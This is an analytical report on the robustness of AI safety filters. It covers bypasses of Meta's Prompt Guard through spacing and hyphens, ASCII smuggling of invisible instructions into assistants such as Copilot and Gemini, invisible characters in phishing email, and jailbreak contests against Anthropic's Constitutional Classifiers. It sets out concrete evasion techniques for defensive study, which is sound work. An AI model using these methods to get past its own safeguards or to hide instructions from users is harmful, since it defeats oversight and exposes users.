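An operator can combine several defences in one service and change any of them overnight without notice, so a published attack may no longer work by the time anyone reads about it. Outsiders learn how well the defences work from security companies that got past them, vendors that fixed weaknesses, and contests that developers paid for. All of these sources are selective. A security company gains attention from a successful attack and has little reason to publish its failures, so a report with 3 working prompts may rest on 3 attempts or on 300, a success rate of 100% or 1%. Vendors also choose which weaknesses to discuss.

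### Meta's Prompt Guard

Meta released Prompt Guard, its small detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, in July 2024. Analysts at Robust Intelligence, a security company now part of Cisco, soon compared it with the general language model that Meta built it from. According to Cisco's *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier*, Meta's training had hardly changed the numbers that represent single letters, which suggested that the detector had learned little about text broken up into letters. Prompt Guard flagged all 450 prompts in a set of harmful requests, but only one of them after the analysts put spaces between the letters and removed the punctuation.

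The initial 100% is weak evidence that the detector could tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, because the analysts report no test on harmless prompts and the first Prompt Guard could label a text as an injection just for containing an instruction. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, the documentation of a software library that runs the detector, states that this score covers harmless instructions as well as malicious ones. Even so, the spacing clearly stopped the detector from flagging the prompts. Cisco also says that language models understand the spaced-out prompts, but gives no count of harmful answers.

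According to Cisco, Meta acknowledged the problem and fixed it. The DragonHPC library includes a function that preprocesses text for the detector by removing spaces that break up larger tokens. Developers who load the model without this step are still exposed to the original weakness.

Meta followed with Prompt Guard 2 in 2025. hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's description, lists a larger training set, a training method that penalizes confident false alarms, and a tokenizer modified to resist inserted spaces and fragmented words. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the larger of the two models caught 97.5% of the jailbreaks in Meta's private English test, compared with 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard. Meta credits the training method for most of this gain. The card gives no separate result for altered text, so the figures don't show how much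 the modified tokenizer helped.

Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, found two ways around Prompt Guard 2 within weeks. The simpler one was to put hyphens inside a few important words, after which the detector rated one malicious prompt 98.9% likely to be safe. The other exploits a repair in Prompt Guard 2, which removes every space before it splits the text into tokens. "Car pet" and "carpet" become the same string, so a detector that had learned to react to "pet" may receive the token "carpet" instead. Most open language models use tokenizers that keep the spaces, so they still receive two words. An attacker can therefore choose neighbouring words that hide a suspicious word from the detector but leave it intact for the model.

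The 2024 fix removed added spaces, but only for developers who used it. Prompt Guard 2 built that protection into the detector. The new tokenizer also applies NFKC, a form of Unicode normalization that leaves Cyrillic look-alikes unchanged. Hyphens still got text past the detector, and removing the spaces also removed word boundaries that the detector needed.

Chester shows a handful of prompts but reports no success rate. One of the prompts that got past the detector also worked on the language model Qwen 2.5, but it only told the model to answer in leetspeak, which safety training gives it no reason to refuse. Chester also had no reliable way to write prompts that the model behind the detector would understand. Meta warns in its card that attackers may design ways around the new version.

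### Hidden instructions in assistants

Unicode contains a block of "tag" characters that correspond to the basic English letters, digits and punctuation but are normally invisible. Many language models can read sentences written in them, so an email or web page can contain instructions that an AI assistant reads but its user doesn't see. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling. Like the use of look-alike letters, it relies on a difference between what appears on screen and what is in the data, but it adds hidden text instead of disguising a visible word.

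In August 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger described how an attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot write a user's data in invisible characters inside a link. SC Media's *ASCII smuggling attack exposes sensitive Microsoft Copilot data* reports that Microsoft had patched the vulnerability. The invisible characters were in Copilot's output, so cleaning incoming text would not have been enough.

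In 2025, Google declined to fix a vulnerability to hidden text that the security company FireTail had found in Gemini. In a harmless demonstration described by Cyber Security News, the visible text was a request for five random words, but hidden text made Gemini print "FireTail" instead. Of the six assistants FireTail tested, DeepSeek and Grok were also vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google called the problem social engineering, which would make it the user's responsibility.

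Google's position has some merit. A hidden instruction can't make an assistant do anything that a visible instruction in the same email couldn't, and removing tag characters would leave the broader problem of planted instructions unsolved. But social engineering normally works on a person who could have noticed the trick, and someone who asks for a summary of an email can't notice text that the screen doesn't show. Removing tag characters would also disrupt less ordinary text than most defences do, since hardly any of it needs them.

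Removing tag characters has a small drawback, because some flag emoji depend on them. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, gives the flag of England as an example in its guidance to developers, and warns them that language models may act on instructions hidden in tags. AWS thus treats hidden tags as a risk to AI applications, whereas Google left the problem to users.

Text can still be hidden in other ways after Unicode tag characters are removed. *Sneaky Bits*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reports that a few vendors had started to handle tags before the text reached the model, but points out that variation selectors can also carry hidden data. FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) describes a related technique that hides malicious text inside an emoji, where a human reviewer can't see it. An assistant that resists one demonstration may still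 be vulnerable. It may have removed the characters, or its model may have read the hidden instruction and ignored it, in which case a better-worded instruction might work.

### Invisible characters in phishing email

Microsoft (2026) accidentally found character-level changes in email on a far larger scale than in any laboratory experiment. Its researchers were searching for hidden instructions to AI assistants, written in invisible Unicode tag characters. Their first search also matched messages containing the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters, so they excluded those. The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

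In the messages the researchers examined, the senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding", presumably to stop filters from recognizing them. These messages contained no hidden instructions. Volume peaked at 2.37 million messages in one day, fell almost to zero every weekend and dropped sharply after 15 May. About 96% of the messages came from web domains that had finance-themed names and advertised business loans and credit.

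More than 99% of the messages triggered protections that didn't depend on the invisible characters, such as checks of the sender, the links and the network address. The rest amounted to up to about 24,000 messages on the busiest day. Other checks may have caught them, but Microsoft doesn't say how many reached an inbox. It also doesn't compare the 99% figure with the rate for ordinary spelling, so we can't tell whether the invisible characters helped. Microsoft could probably make that comparison, since the same campaign ran without the invisible characters before and after this period.

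The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system gives the same result with or without the invisible characters, and treats heavy use of them as suspicious. Getting the same result is little help if the system allows both versions of a message, and the campaign still sent millions of messages through the service.

An email filter has an advantage over one that reads only the text because it can also check the sender and links. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield had only the text to check when Hackett and colleagues tested it in the laboratory, and it let through most of their altered injections. Rare characters can also reveal an attack. Once Microsoft had excluded the three flag emojis that use tag characters, these characters were so unusual in normal email that they made a good warning sign. A misspelling made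 with ordinary letters wouldn't stand out in this way.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more detailed figures on Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first design had one filter that read the request and another that read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both filters on examples that a language model had written from a list of permitted and forbidden topics, the "constitution". They added copies of these examples that were translated, reworded or written in the style of known jailbreaks. Filters trained on more kinds of alteration were generally more robust.

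To test an early version, the researchers invited 405 people to a contest, and about 183 actively took part. The goal was a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and the top prize was $15,000. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports included answers to all ten questions, though nine included answers to more than six.

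This early version would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to use in a real product but should make it hard to bypass.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the contest's prompts to see what each layer of protection contributed. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. This rate was low because the contestants had often changed what they were asking for to get past the filters. Safety training alone lowered the rate to 14%, adding an input filter lowered it to 2%, and adding an output filter as well lowered it to 0.5%.

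A second version, built to block questions about chemical weapons, was far more practical. On a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, though refusals of harmless chemistry questions rose more. The cost of running the model increased by 23.7%.

Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants got past at least one of eight questions, and estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got past all eight, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have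 to test the instructions in practice.

#### Later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how people later beat the two-filter design. Some attackers scattered a request through a longer text and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could interpret it without the request. The output filter checked only the answer, so it could not detect the harm in those cases.

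The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and answer together. It cost more to run, so they added a smaller filter to select which conversations it should check. In the final version, a probe on the model's internal activity does this selection. The table counts attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

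| System | Attack queries | Serious attacks found | Per 100,000 queries (calculated) | Cost, first design = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

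The last design clearly adds less to the cost of running the model than the first. If the first added about 24%, as the 2025 version did, the last adds less than 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain because the first and last systems faced only 14 serious attacks between them, and the questions and prizes changed between contests. Even if the two systems were equally robust, the attacks would split 13 to 1 or more unevenly in the last one's favour about 15% of the time.

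Most queries in a contest are exploratory, so the rates per query look tiny. These rates can't be compared with the power law for repeated attempts, which describes how often random changes succeed on a fixed set of requests. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can also reuse it.

Paid contests may underestimate what skilled attackers can do. No contestant found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the contest did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. They also thank the British and American governments' AI testing institutes for attacking versions of the system, but don't report what those tests found. The final version guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results are weak evidence about Anthropic's models of late 2026.

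OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first filter looks for a sensitive topic, such as biology, rather than an attack. Detecting a topic is easier, but the filter might still miss the topic if someone altered every word that reveals it, at least until the model started to answer in ordinary spelling.

#### How much of this involved altered characters?

Spacing changes, misspellings and similar tricks probably played little part in the successful attacks in Anthropic's first contest and public demonstration. The strongest reports in the contest mostly reworded the questions to sound harmless, or drew very long answers that scored points through their length. The methods that worked best in the demonstration included ciphers and encodings, role-play, harmless code words and planted instructions. Ciphers and encodings also alter characters, but a reader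 has to decode them, unlike misspelled text. Anthropic gives no count for each method, so nobody can work out what share of the attacks used spacing or misspellings.

Contestants were free to misspell words, but the most successful reports relied on other methods, which is some evidence that misspelling was less effective. It is unknown how many people tried it and failed. The filters were trained on many kinds of altered text, which may have made misspelling an unattractive choice.

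Character-level changes did appear in the answers. In one illustration of the later attacks, the model reassembles a hidden request and then writes its answer with symbols between the letters, so the output filter has no normally spelled answer to check. Such disguises also make the model worse at its task. Two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those two results is worrying because someone may find a disguise that lowers the score much less.

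The probe in Anthropic's final system might help against respelled requests because it reads all of the model's layers. When requests to Llama 3 were respelled, Aswal and Jaiswal's probes still detected harm in the middle layers but failed in the last ones. Anthropic's probe worked less well when it read fewer layers. However, Cunningham and colleagues give no separate result for misspelled text.

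### Monitoring repeated attempts

Contestants in Anthropic's demonstration could trigger the filters repeatedly without losing access. Retrying a request with random changes also depends on keeping access after many blocked attempts. Anthropic suggests that a real service could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the filters, investigate them, and update the filters when it finds a weakness. It made no such updates during the demonstration, so the results don't show how much this would help. In its model card for Prompt Guard 2, Meta likewise recommends using the detector to identify people who repeatedly attempt attacks.

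Attackers and ordinary users seem to differ enough in how often they are refused for a service to find attackers by counting refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues counted attack queries, they included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. The final system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a hundredth of that threshold. Suppose a service reviews any account with five refusals in 1,000 messages. If refusals fell at random on ordinary users, about 1 in 6,000 of them would reach five. Someone with a refusal rate of 5% would reach five after about 100 messages.

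Chemists and biology students will set off these filters much more often than other people, and the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate filters did. Automatic suspensions would mostly hurt these users, so a person should review the messages before any account is suspended. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts.

If a misspelled request gets past the filter and the model then refuses it, the filter records nothing, so the user can try again without adding to the count. To catch these attempts, a service would have to count the model's refusals too. It could also compare each message with the user's earlier ones after normalization, which undoes the spelling changes and makes a hundred respellings of one request look much more alike.
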